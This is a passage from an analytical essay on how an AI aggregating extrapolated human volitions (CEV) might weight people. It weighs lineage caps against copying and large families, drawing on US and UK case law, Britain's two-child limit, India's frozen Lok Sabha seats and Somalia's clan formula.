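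Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented. He wrote that children cannot control how many siblings they have, so treating them differently on that basis resembles treating them differently for being illegitimate. He also objected to depriving children in order to give their parents an incentive.

The choice between the two cases as a guide depends on whether weight in an extrapolation is more like money or more like a vote. For welfare payments, the Court asked only whether Maryland had a reasonable basis for its rule. In *Plyler*, it gave schooling more protection, partly because missing school does lasting damage and partly because schooling prepares people to take part in politics. A footnote describes even stronger protection for voting. Citizens must be able to take part in state elections on equal terms because voting protects all their other rights, so a state that restricts it needs a compelling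 reason and a precisely tailored rule.

Weight in CEV is much more like a vote than a welfare payment, because it helps decide everything else and nobody can make up a shortfall by getting a job. Stopping a trillion copies from taking over would be a compelling reason for a cap, but a cap that also halves the weight of two sisters isn't precisely tailored to that purpose.

*Weber* also bears on the two reasons Bostrom and Shulman give for limiting the political power of illegally made copies. Its principle rules out reducing a copy's weight to discourage whoever made it, but not reducing it to limit the damage.

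A person's share depends on other people's children under every rule, as a defender of caps can reply, but the amounts differ enormously. Under the headcount rule, ten siblings reduce a child's share of the world's total by about one part in 830 million. With a cap of 1, they reduce it by more than 90 percent. Each new person has to reduce someone's share, but the reduction is too small for anyone to notice if it is spread across all of humanity. In a brief quoted by one of the *Dandridge* dissents, the federal government favoured a similar solution for welfare, in which a state short of money cuts every family's payment by the same percentage. Cutting every weight by the same percentage wouldn't work as a cap, because only the ratios between weights matter.

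### A daughter who disagrees

Suppose the eleventh child in a family left her parents' church at eighteen. A cap meant to stop her father from gaining influence by having more children still reduces hers. People once raised a similar complaint about the idea that the head of a household can represent everyone in it.

The philosopher James Mill defended that idea in his *Essay on Government* (1820). He argued that people whose interests are included in those of others "may be struck off without inconvenience" from the electorate. He meant children, because he thought their parents shared their interests, and women, because he thought almost all of them shared the interests of their fathers or husbands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *James Mill*, he publicly supported votes only for male heads of household over forty. His son, John Stuart Mill, called the paragraph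 the worst his father ever wrote. Critics noticed that it contradicted two of James Mill's premises, that each person is the best judge of their own interests and that anybody with unchecked power will abuse it.

William Thompson and Anna Wheeler replied to Mill at book length in *Appeal of one half of the human race* (1825). Thompson did most of the writing, but he called himself the "scribe" of Wheeler's sentiments, and *'Political…Civil and Domestic Slavery'* treats her as a co-author. They pointed out that Mill had said "almost all" women and then excluded all of them. They imagined him meeting a dozen smugglers on a country walk, and a judge who finds almost all of the thirteen men guilty and so sentences all thirteen to transportation. Even on Mill's theory, widows and unmarried women without fathers had no man to represent them. An adult daughter living at home shared her father's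 interests only as his servants and animals did, in that they would all probably be treated better if he prospered.

The smugglers are a good answer to anyone who defends a cap by saying that relatives think alike. In the American survey of twins and their families, the average correlation between a parent's attitudes and a child's was 0.23. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 57 percent of children are on the same side of the middle as their parent on a typical topic, compared with 50 percent for strangers. It would be an exaggeration to say that "almost all" children are on their parent's side.

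A lineage cap is milder than Mill's scheme, which would have given the daughter no weight. Under the cap, the AI extrapolates her own volition and gives it a weight of 1/11. Her volition stops counting separately only if the lineage bargains as a bloc with one representative.

A defender could also say that the cap has nothing to do with similarity and only limits how many people one founder can bring into the count. This would answer the daughter's complaint that a cap meant to discount repetition shouldn't apply to her, since she isn't repeating anybody. But it revives the earlier complaint, because she would then be penalized for what her father did.

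### Groups with larger families

A cap can fall much more heavily on some religious, ethnic or income groups than on others even if it applies the same rule to everyone. The Pew Research Center's *The Changing Global Religious Landscape* (2017) put average fertility for 2015 to 2020 at 2.9 children per woman among Muslims, 2.6 among Christians and 1.6 among people with no religion. World Bank figures for 2023 put it at about 4.5 in low-income countries and 1.5 in high-income ones. The gap can be even wider within one country. In Israel, ultra-Orthodox Jewish women have more than six children on average, and secular Jewish women have about two.

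Suppose that every couple has the average number of children, that the parents have died, and that each parent leaves one unit of weight for the children to share. In a low-income country, where the average is 4.5 children, each child then has a weight of 2/4.5, or 0.44. In a high-income country, where the average is 1.5, each child has a weight of 2/1.5, or 1.33, which is three times as much.

A threshold of 10 reduces the weight of people in large families but not small ones. Under a female-line rule, if a woman has six children and her three daughters have six each, her line has 25 members while everyone is alive, so each has a weight of 0.4. If she had two children and her one daughter also had two, the line would have five members, all at full weight.

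Counting families also understates the burden. Maryland's welfare limit affected only about one family in thirteen, but it affected a larger share of children because large families have more of them. If nine couples have one child each and a tenth couple has nine, only one family in ten is large, but it has half the children.

Headcounts aren't neutral between groups either. Suppose two communities each start with a thousand couples and marry only among themselves. Couples in one have six children each, and couples in the other have two. Under the headcount rule, the faster-growing community has 75 percent of the next generation's weight and 90 percent of the one after that. If each founder's descendants instead share a fixed unit of weight, each community keeps half the total. A commenter under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* listed cultures that encourage high birth rates, along with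 Dr. Evil's copying, as ways one kind of mind might crowd out the others.

The comparison seems unfair to people whose customs are centuries older than CEV. It also assumes that a community is entitled to keep its share of the founding generation, which needs a separate argument. The majority in *Dandridge* considered it important that nobody had alleged that Maryland's rule had a racially discriminatory purpose or effect. Given current birth rates, the designer of a low worldwide cap could deny such a purpose but not such an effect, and much of the burden would fall on the poor and the devout.

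### Children who would not otherwise exist

Another reply to the eleventh child is that she owes her existence to the large family she complains about. This reply relies on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a fourteen-year-old girl decides to have a child and gives it a bad start in life because she is so young. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, from a different egg and sperm, so the child she had could never have had a better start. If its life is worth living, it is hard to say that she made it worse off, even though it seems that she should have waited for its sake.

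By the same reasoning, if the eleventh child's parents had stopped at ten, she would never have existed and would have had no weight at all. Instead she has a life worth living and a weight of 1/11, so it is hard to see what complaint she has.

This may be a good defence of her parents, but it doesn't defend the cap. She already exists when the AI combines people's volitions, so whether it gives her a weight of 1/11 or 1 has no effect on whether she was born. She is comparing herself with her neighbour, who has a weight of 1, not with a world in which she doesn't exist.

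The reply doesn't work at all against her eldest brother. He would still have existed if his parents had stopped after him, and would have had a weight of 1, but each younger sibling has reduced his weight.

The reply would also excuse too much. Willie Mae Weber's younger child, born after Stokes died, would not have existed without the relationship that Louisiana refused to recognise. The U.S. Supreme Court still held that the state should treat this child like a legitimate child born after the father's death. Bostrom and Shulman similarly advise against creating digital minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would endorse their own creation.

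The argument is stronger when somebody exists because of the cap itself. Suppose a government would ban copying unless copies shared one vote. A copy made under that law can't say it would otherwise have had a full vote, because otherwise nobody would have made it. Something similar happens over long periods. Parfit observed that a major policy gradually changes who meets whom and when they conceive, so after a few centuries perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy. People born that long after a cap began can't claim that it made their lives worse. They can still ask why the AI should count them for less than other people now that they exist.

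### What members of small families lose

An only child today has about one part in 8.3 billion of the total weight. If Dr. Evil adds a trillion copies of himself, her share becomes about 121 times smaller, although her weight is still 1.

Equal counting entitles an only child to count for as much as anyone else, but not to a fixed fraction of the total. When the couple next door have a baby, her fraction falls, and the baby has as good a claim as she does. Similarly, Shulman and Bostrom note that digital minds could soon outnumber humans, which would strengthen the digital minds' collective claims. If every copy has equal standing, an only child outvoted by copies has no complaint against them or against the rule that counts them.

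She may well have one against the founder. Suppose a landowner moves a thousand loyal tenants into a village a week before it votes on his new mill. The tenants are entitled to vote, but the villagers can reasonably say that he has cheated them. Bostrom and Shulman think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the people already here, so that an arrangement acceptable to nearly everyone remains possible. They warn that if nobody regulates reproduction, whatever reproduces fastest in the very short run will override the values of existing electorates.

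We can weigh the two sides by comparing what one person on each side stands to lose. Suppose a lineage has *n* members and *P* people live outside it, each with a weight of 1. An outsider has about 1/*P* of the total if the lineage has a cap of 1, and 1/(*n* + *P*) if it has no cap. Lacking a cap therefore costs each outsider about

*n*/(*P*(*n* + *P*))

If the lineage is large, the cap takes away nearly all of each member's share, or about 1/(*n* + *P*). The outsider's loss divided by the member's loss is then *n*/*P*.

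Each outsider would lose about 120 times as much without a cap as each of Dr. Evil's trillion copies would lose with one. In a family of eleven, each sibling would lose about 750 million times as much from the cap as each outsider would lose without it. The losses are equal when the lineage is as large as the rest of humanity. That threshold for a cap is probably too high, since a lineage can block other people's plans long before it reaches half of the total. But no plausible adjustment would lower the threshold to the size of a human family.

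### Gentler rules

The table compares a cap of 1 with four gentler rules in three cases. In the middle column, a founder has had a thousand children to gain influence. The last two columns show the total weight of the children or copies.

| Rule | Each of eleven siblings | The founder's 1,000 children | A trillion copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap of 1 | 0.09 | 1 | 1 |
| Founder loses their own weight | 1 | 1,000 | 1 trillion |
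| Cap of 1 if the founder sought influence | 1 | 1, if someone can prove it | 1, if someone can prove it |
| Cap of 1, but independent members keep full weight | 0.09 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 | 1, if none is independent |
| Threshold of 10,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Limiting only the founder fits the principle in *Weber* best, because it places the burden on the person who made the choice. It is useless as a penalty after the fact, because Dr. Evil would happily give up one unit of weight in exchange for a trillion. It could work only beforehand, by limiting how many people a founder may create. For digital minds, that would require intrusive enforcement. Bostrom and Shulman think a society would have to be able to monitor privately owned computers, perhaps using digital inspectors that report whether they found a crime and then forget everything they saw.

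A cap that applies only to people who raised their numbers to gain influence would spare nearly all parents. Gunnar_Zarncke defended a test of intention in the thread under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*. His first version covered every deliberate change in numbers, including birth control, so a couple who planned their two children would have failed it, while a couple who had ten by accident would have passed. He then narrowed it to people who set out to increase their own share of CEV.

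Such people must be very rare among ordinary parents. In *Weber*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier remark that it would be "farfetched" to think women have children outside marriage in order to collect damages when those children die. Couples are no more likely to raise eleven children to gain a billionth of the weight in an extrapolation. Mixed motives are harder to judge. A couple might have ten children because their faith encourages it, and also hope that the faith will spread. The natural test is whether they would have had fewer if the children didn't count in the extrapolation. A court could only guess, but an AI able to extrapolate the couple's volitions might work it out, since it would already have to understand how they make decisions.

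Even perfect proof of a father's motive would not make the test fair to his children. Two families might each have a thousand children, equally innocent and equally varied in their opinions, yet one family's children would have a thousandth of the other's weight because of their father's motive. The test also would not protect anyone from a scientist who makes trillions of copies of himself for research.

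Releasing members who show independent values from the cap addresses the objection about the daughter who left the church. It also does little harm to outsiders, because the people it releases don't do what the founder wants. But disagreement is a poor test of independence, since a sister might examine her parents' religion carefully for years and decide they were right. If five siblings leave the church and five stay, the five who left would have a total weight of 5, while the five who stayed would share 1. The AI would then treat an evenly divided family as overwhelmingly secular. For devout communities, this would be worse than an ordinary cap, which leaves the balance within each family unchanged.

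A better test is whether the sister would hold the same beliefs if her parents had held different ones. This may not have a definite answer, since it depends on an upbringing she never had. The test would also have to cover the decisions that matter to the founder. Otherwise his copies could pass by having independent tastes in music, even if he gave them all the same plan for the universe.

A high threshold avoids most of these difficulties because applying it doesn't require examining anybody's beliefs or motives. *Weber* accepts that states often draw somewhat arbitrary lines to avoid difficult questions of proof. The threshold needs a time limit, because a lineage that keeps growing will eventually pass any threshold. Suppose we count only births and acts of copying from the past century. If everyone in a lineage has six children at 25, a founder born a century ago has 6 + 36 + 216 +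 1,296 descendants, or 1,554. With ten children each, the total is 11,110. A threshold of 10,000 would spare nearly every human family, including very large ones, and limit Dr. Evil to about one part in 830,000 of the total weight.

Under the time limit, a family could still grow without bound over many centuries. That seems acceptable, because such slow growth gives everyone else plenty of time to respond and the descendants plenty of time to change their minds.

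The copies would still have a complaint, because each of the trillion would have a hundred-millionth of an ordinary person's weight without having chosen to exist or to be so numerous. Stopping Dr. Evil before he made them would have been the only way to avoid this.

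## Incentives and evasion under a cap

A cap takes away Dr. Evil's main reason for making a trillion copies, so he might never make them. But it only removes the gain from extra like-minded descendants. It doesn't penalize having them, and a determined founder still has other ways to get more weight in the extrapolation.

### What a founder gains or loses by having children

Suppose a founder has *n* children and a fraction *a* of them share his main goal. Under the headcount rule, the people who hold the goal have a total weight of 1 + *an*. Under an equal split with a cap of 1, they have

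(1 + *an*)/(*n* + 1)

If all the children agree with him, *a* is 1 and the second total is always 1. He loses nothing by sharing his weight with people who want what he wants, so he has the same influence with a trillion obedient copies as he had alone.

He might therefore make the copies anyway, in case the cap fails. If there is one chance in a million that the programmers drop the cap or the AI fails to recognise the copies, his expected share of the total is about 8,000 times what it would be without them. To deter him, a lineage's total weight would have to fall as the lineage grew, which would be even harder on the children than an ordinary cap.

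Under a cap, a parent's goal loses weight when her children don't share it. If a woman has four children and only two share her goal, its weight falls from 1 to 0.6, and the other 0.4 goes to people who want something else. Under the headcount rule, she would keep her own weight whatever her children thought. A cap therefore rewards parents for controlling their children's opinions, through a strict upbringing or by choosing embryos, and for making copies of themselves instead of having children. Dr. Evil's goal loses no weight when he makes his trillion copies, while a tolerant mother may pass most of her weight to people who disagree with her.

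With a threshold of 10,000, each descendant up to the limit adds a full weight, so a parent has no more reason to control her children than she has now. Dr. Evil would have reason to make 9,999 copies but no reason to make more.

### When a relative's death pays

If survivors absorb a dead member's share, each of them gains when a relative dies. In a lineage of *n* people with a cap of *C*, a death raises each survivor's weight from *C*/*n* to *C*/(*n* − 1). The gain is negligible in a lineage of a thousand, but in a lineage of two siblings, the survivor's weight doubles. People also have a reason to hope that their siblings stay childless, because each new member reduces everyone else's share.

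Gunnar_Zarncke's comparison with inheritance, in the thread under *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit*, also covers murder. An heir who kills another heir after the rich ancestor dies usually forfeits their own share, but one who kills before then still gains unless the will makes an exception. A cap would need a similar exception for killings before the count.

If a dead member's share lapses, the survivors gain no weight from the death and so have no motive to kill for it. If five of eleven siblings die, the other six keep 1/11 each, and the lineage's total falls to 6/11. But this gives outsiders a motive to kill. Another commenter in the thread worried that counting whoever is alive leaves room for "gaming by genocide," since killing half of a hostile group halves its weight. If the survivors instead absorb the dead members' shares, an attacker gains nothing unless he kills the entire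 lineage.

Letting survivors absorb a dead person's share rewards people for killing their relatives, while the other rule rewards them for killing enemies. The incentive to kill enemies seems worse, because armies have destroyed whole peoples for much less than the future of the universe. A reasonable compromise is to let survivors absorb the share but exclude anyone responsible for the death. People would still gain by outliving their relatives, but they wouldn't have to do anything wrong.

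### Followers and straw founders

Because a cap on descent doesn't apply to recruits, a founder with money would spend it on missionaries instead of children.

This is probably an improvement, because extrapolation should remove followers who joined for money or because somebody lied to them, leaving the founder only those who would still agree with him if they knew more. The exception is a founder who can alter adults directly. If he edits the uploads of a million unrelated volunteers so that they want what he wants, each keeps a full weight, and no cap on lineages would reduce that weight.

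If a lineage consists of everyone that one person has ordered, he could also pay strangers to act as founders by ordering copies of him in their own names. With a cap of 1, he would need about 8.3 billion of these straw founders to match the rest of humanity. With a threshold of 10,000, he would need only 830,000, because each could order 10,000 copies at full weight. A higher threshold is therefore better for human families but easier to exploit in this way.

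Counting lineages by template would defeat the straw founders, since all the copies come from one man. But he could then copy a stranger without her consent, as the admirer copied the singer, and gain nearly all her weight by editing the copies to agree with him. To prevent both tricks, a copy could draw weight only from a person who was its template and willingly commissioned it. Copies without such a person would get no weight, although they would be no more to blame than other copies.

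The fractional rule for two-parent families needs no trickery at all, since a founder with a thousand partners already benefits from their units.

### Keeping descent secret

Eleven siblings whose parents have died share one unit of weight. If the family conceals one sibling's parentage, that sibling counts as an unrelated person with a weight of 1, and the weight of each of the others rises from 1/11 to 1/10. The family's total doubles and every member gains, so none of them has a reason to report the concealment.

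A cap therefore needs a record of everybody's descent, because a person with a missing entry could have unknown parents or be hiding their lineage. Parents' own statements aren't enough. *Infertility doctor secretly fathered dozens of children who created their own family* (Langfitt, 2026) describes dozens of people from around Philadelphia who learned decades later that an infertility doctor was their biological father. Nobody had been trying to manipulate a count, yet the records would have put these half-siblings in dozens of separate lineages.

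DNA tests can find relatives like these, but only among people who take them. Uploads are harder to trace. One commenter under *Ideas wanted* argued that a state could license copying only by abolishing free software and open hardware, since any computer outside its control might hold an illegal copy. Another commenter thought a mind could learn to pass as a typical member of the population while running a program hostile to everyone else's values.

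Evasion is a serious problem for an electoral register but a smaller one for CEV. An AI able to work out what eight billion people would want on reflection could presumably also compare their DNA and find siblings who have no birth certificate. An upload with rewritten memories might still deceive it.

### People who already have very large families

The Japanese businessman Mitsutoki Shigeta, who had 16 babies through surrogates in Thailand, is said to have wanted children for their votes. The founder of a clinic that recruited some of the surrogates told the Associated Press in 2014 that Shigeta wanted 10 to 15 babies a year until he died and hoped to win an election with his family's votes, according to Khaosod English (2018). But Shigeta told the court that he wanted a large family to share his inheritance, BioEdge reports. The court found no evidence of trafficking and gave him custody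 of 13 of the children, according to NDTV.

The story about votes rests on one person's memory of a conversation. Even if it is true, the plan was poor. Fifteen children a year for fifty years is 750 people, who might decide a village election but would have only one part in 11 million of the weight in CEV.

Shigeta's case is more useful as a test of record-keeping. The South China Morning Post's *How Japanese businessman Mitsutoki Shigeta fathered 16 surrogate babies* describes births at nine Bangkok hospitals and birth certificates from at least five district offices. Some of the surrogates told police they had been instructed to falsely say they had had an affair with him. Yet all the babies were registered at his condominium's address, so one central register could have connected them.

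*The Chinese Billionaires Having Dozens of U.S.-Born Babies Via Surrogate* (Long, Foldy and Wei, 2025) describes how court clerks in Los Angeles noticed by chance that the same name, Xu Bo, was on several surrogacy petitions. Xu, a Chinese video game executive, was seeking parental rights to at least four unborn children and had at least eight more born or on the way. In 2023 he told the judge that he hoped to have about 20 children, all boys, who would one day take over his business, and she refused his request for parental rights.

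Nobody outside Xu's circle seems to know how many children he has. After a former girlfriend claimed more than 300, his company said "only a little over 100", according to IBTimes UK. Black Enterprise reports that the company later accused the newspaper of fabricating information. In October 2026 the head of one surrogacy agency told CBS News (*U.S. surrogate for Chinese billionaire says she trusted agency to "protect surrogates"*) that he had not known Xu was building a massive family. This is believable, since another agency owner told Long and colleagues about a client whose order for 100 children was spread over several agencies. A cap that relied on agencies to report large orders would miss clients whose orders were split this way.

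Long and colleagues put the cost at up to $200,000 per child. At that price, Xu's estimated $1.1 billion fortune (Fortune, 2025) would pay for 5,500 children, or one part in 1.5 million of the total weight. Matching the weight of the rest of humanity would cost about $1.7 quadrillion, excluding the cost of raising the children.

Sperm donors can reach such numbers far more easily. *The Dutchman with 550 kids, Telegram's founder with 100* (Stadtmauer, 2026) gives two examples in its title. But a donor doesn't raise the children, so he has little control over what they come to believe.

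Several of the surrogacy clients did want a lasting organisation. The head of a network of fertility clinics told Long and colleagues about customers who hoped to found "an unstoppable family dynasty." A cap on weight would hardly discourage them, because heirs can run a company or marry into powerful families however little weight an AI gives their volitions.

### Britain's two-child limit

Nobody has tried a lineage cap on extrapolated volitions, but governments have limited what families, regions and clans gain by growing. From April 2017 to April 2026, the United Kingdom paid the child element of its main means-tested benefits for at most two children per family, with an exemption for children born before 6 April 2017. George Osborne, the minister who announced the limit, wanted families on benefits to face "the same financial choices" as working families, according to the Institute for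 Fiscal Studies' *Two-child limit*.

The limit worked like a threshold cap of two, but on money instead of weight. In an example from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, a single parent of three who had no job lost £3,455 a year, or 14 percent of the family's income. The family still received child benefit, a smaller payment, for all three children, but received the child element for only two.

The officials who designed the limit also had to decide when a parent was not responsible for a family's growth. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit claimants statistics on the two child limit policy, April 2026* (2026) lists four exceptions:

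- extra children in a multiple birth
- children probably conceived without consent
- children adopted from care
- children living with relatives or others who kept them out of care

A lineage cap would need similar exceptions for multiple births if it aimed to stop people from manufacturing supporters, since parents don't plan triplets to gain votes. But the exceptions would have to exclude cloning and embryo-splitting, or a founder could avoid the cap by having a thousand children in a single multiple birth.

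The limit had little effect on births. *Does cutting child benefits reduce fertility in larger families?* (Reader, Portes and Patrick, 2025) used official birth records to compare third and later births with earlier ones, before and after the change, in poorer and better-off families. It found "little to no decline" among the families affected. The Child Poverty Action Group's *Has the two-child limit affected how many children families have?* reports a 2022 estimate that births fell by only 5 percent, or about 5,600 a year.

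Interviews in the same briefing suggest why. Some parents had not planned the pregnancy. One mother learned about the limit only after her third child was born, and another had been financially secure when she decided to have a fourth. A Muslim father said money didn't affect the decision. In their summary for the Cato Institute, Reader and colleagues add that policymakers may have misunderstood how parents make such decisions.

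The limit mostly hurt children. In April 2026, 478,120 households in Great Britain, home to 1.7 million children, did not receive the payment for at least one child. The Department for Work and Pensions' *Removing the two-child limit on Universal Credit* (2025) estimates that about 300,000 children were in poverty that year because of the limit, and that the number would have reached 450,000 by 2029–30. Both estimates come from a model that assumes nobody changes their behaviour, which is reasonable here because the birth rate moved so little.

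In *R (on the application of SC, CB and 8 children)* (2021), the UK Supreme Court unanimously dismissed an appeal by two mothers and their children, who had challenged the limit. It accepted that the limit treated children in larger families differently, but held that saving public money and keeping the system fair to other families justified this. The Court said that whether Parliament had made the right choice was a political question that legal reasoning could not answer. It also found that the limit was not meant to influence women's decisions about having children, which fits poorly with Osborne's remark about financial choices.

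Parliament later repealed the two-child limit in a law passed on 18 March 2026, according to the UK government's *Two-child limit scrapped*, and the repeal took effect on 6 April.

If losing £3,000 a year barely changes how many children people have, losing a fraction of one eight-billionth of the weight in an extrapolation won't change it either. For ordinary families, a cap would have the drawbacks of the British limit without any effect on births. The evidence doesn't extend to Dr. Evil, who makes copies only for their weight and would respond to a rule that made them worthless. The harm from the British limit doesn't carry over directly either, since having little weight in the extrapolation doesn't by itself make a person go hungry.

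### India's frozen seats

India has limited the political reward for population growth since 1976, when Parliament froze each state's share of seats in the Lok Sabha, the lower house, based on the 1971 census. The southern states have argued that they should not lose seats for slowing their population growth, as the Hindustan Times' *The population politics behind the 1976 freeze* (2026) explains. The freeze was due to end in 2001, but Parliament extended it until the first census after 2026.

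The effect on individual voters is now large. In the 2011 census, Tamil Nadu in the south had 72 million people and 39 seats, while Uttar Pradesh in the north had 200 million and 80. Each seat in Uttar Pradesh represented 35 percent more people than each seat in Tamil Nadu. Dividing the 543 seats in proportion to the 2011 population would have given Tamil Nadu about 32 and Uttar Pradesh about 90.

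The approaching deadline reopened the argument in 2026. Delimitation, the redrawing of constituencies, can move boundaries within a state or seats between states. Open Magazine's *What is Delimitation* identifies moving seats between states as the sharper dispute. Retired judge Kurian Joseph's committee had proposed keeping the freeze for 100 years, according to LiveLaw's *Why Justice Kurian Joseph Committee Recommended 100-Year Freeze On Lok Sabha Seats* (2026).

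In the first week of December 2026, India's parliament passed a package that enlarges the Lok Sabha and fixes the states' shares of seats until 2051. IANS's *No reduction in southern states' LS seats after delimitation* (2026) reports that the home minister told the upper house the number of seats would rise by 50 percent and no southern state would lose any. Every state's seats grow by the same proportion, so the increase doesn't change the relative weight of their voters. The Hindustan Times' *A bigger Lok Sabha, a wider imbalance* (2026) concluded that India has drifted further from "one person, one vote, one value."

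The freeze is close to a conserved share in which everyone alive in 1971 starts with one unit. A state's total stays fixed, so each birth dilutes the votes of the state's own residents and nobody else's. But a family can gain weight by moving from Uttar Pradesh to Tamil Nadu, whereas nobody can change their ancestry. The freeze also acts on governments, which can run family planning programmes and have an interest in keeping seats. Parents have no such interest, so the freeze could have worked as intended without influencing any couple directly.

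India's experience also suggests that temporary caps can be hard to end. A freeze meant to last 25 years will now last 75, and ending it requires a larger adjustment as populations diverge. The lower house passed the latest amendment by 363 votes to 166. According to Governance Now's *Why India's North-South representation debate can no longer be postponed* (2026), it would have fallen short of the required two-thirds if the 22 members of the DMK, a party from Tamil Nadu, had voted against it. The states that gain from a freeze keep their extra seats when Parliament votes on extending it. CEV would have the same difficulty if a capped first round decided whether to keep the cap, because small lineages would have extra weight in that decision.

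### Somalia's clan formula

Somalia has come closest to capping lineages themselves. Since a peace conference in 2000, its leaders have divided seats in parliament by the 4.5 formula, which gives one share to each of four large clan families (the Darod, Hawiye, Dir and Digil-Mirifle) and half a share to all other groups combined. In the 275-member lower house, each of the four families has 61 seats and the other groups share 31.

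Somalis trace clan membership through the father's line, so each person belongs to one clan family. The formula gives four clan families equal shares and a fifth group half a share, without counting their members, so a clan family that doubled in size would still have 61 seats.

The formula is hardest to defend in its treatment of the fifth group, which includes the Somali Bantu, many of whom descend from enslaved people, as well as coastal trading communities and several occupational castes. They share no founder, and the formula puts them together only because they are outside the four large families. If they make up a third of the population, as some estimates suggest, each member has a quarter of the representation of a person from a large clan family. The formula favours the groups that were strongest when the leaders agreed on it, although a cap on lineages should favour small groups.

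Descent has not been completely fixed either. Weaker Somali groups have traditionally attached themselves to stronger clans for protection, and some have adopted the stronger clan's genealogy. Under a lineage cap, people would have the opposite incentive, to leave a large lineage for a small one.

Members of a clan don't share its weight equally. In Somalia's 2021–22 election, elders helped choose panels of 101 delegates, and each panel filled one seat. About 28,000 people could vote, out of a population of more than 15 million. CEV would avoid this problem by extrapolating each member's volition separately instead of asking an elder to speak for them.

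Somalia's federal government has tried to move towards individual voting. In 2024 parliament approved constitutional changes for direct elections, and in December 2025 Mogadishu elected its local councils by popular vote for the first time since 1969. The federal states of Puntland and Jubaland rejected the new system, and opposition parties boycotted the vote in Mogadishu. The dispute was partly about who would control the elections. But the 4.5 formula was also a settlement among armed groups after a civil war, and a clan that accepted a fixed share in return for peace has reason to fear that individual voting could reduce it.
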